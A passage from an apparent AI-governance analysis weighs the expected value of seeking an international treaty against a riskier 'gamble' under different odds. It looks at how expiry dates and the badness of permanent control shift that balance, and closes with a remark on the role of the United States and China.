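| It leaks and a secret project launches | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| It hardens into permanent control | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Value of trying for a treaty | | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

The treaty is clearly better than the gamble with good odds and slightly better with middling odds. With poor odds, the continuation value falls to 0.33 and the gamble is better, although the gamble itself is unchanged. If the three bad outcomes keep the proportions of the middle column, the treaty needs about a 25% chance of holding to match the gamble.

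The treaty can do well with such modest odds because an early failure loses only 0.04. The race resumes and the gamble is still available, in slightly worse conditions. Hardening loses 0.34. In the middle column, moving ten percentage points from hardening to early failure would raise the treaty's value from 0.47 to 0.50. An expiry date is meant to do roughly this, but it might also end a treaty that was working. On these values, an expiry date is worth having unless it lowers the chance of success by more than six percentage points for every ten points of hardening it prevents.

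The result depends heavily on how bad permanent control would be. If it were worth −1, the gamble's value would fall to 0.22, because the gamble also has a 20% chance of a bad lock-in. An early failure of the treaty, which leads back to the gamble, would be worth about 0.18 instead of 0.4. The treaty would still be clearly better with good odds, at 0.43. With middling odds it would be worth 0.18, so the gamble would now be slightly better, and with poor odds it would be worth −0.07.

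A company or a small country has little influence over the odds of a treaty, but the United States and China mostly determine them. If either refuses to negotiate and then cites the poor chances of a treaty as its reason to launch, its case depends on a low value of waiting that it helped to cause.
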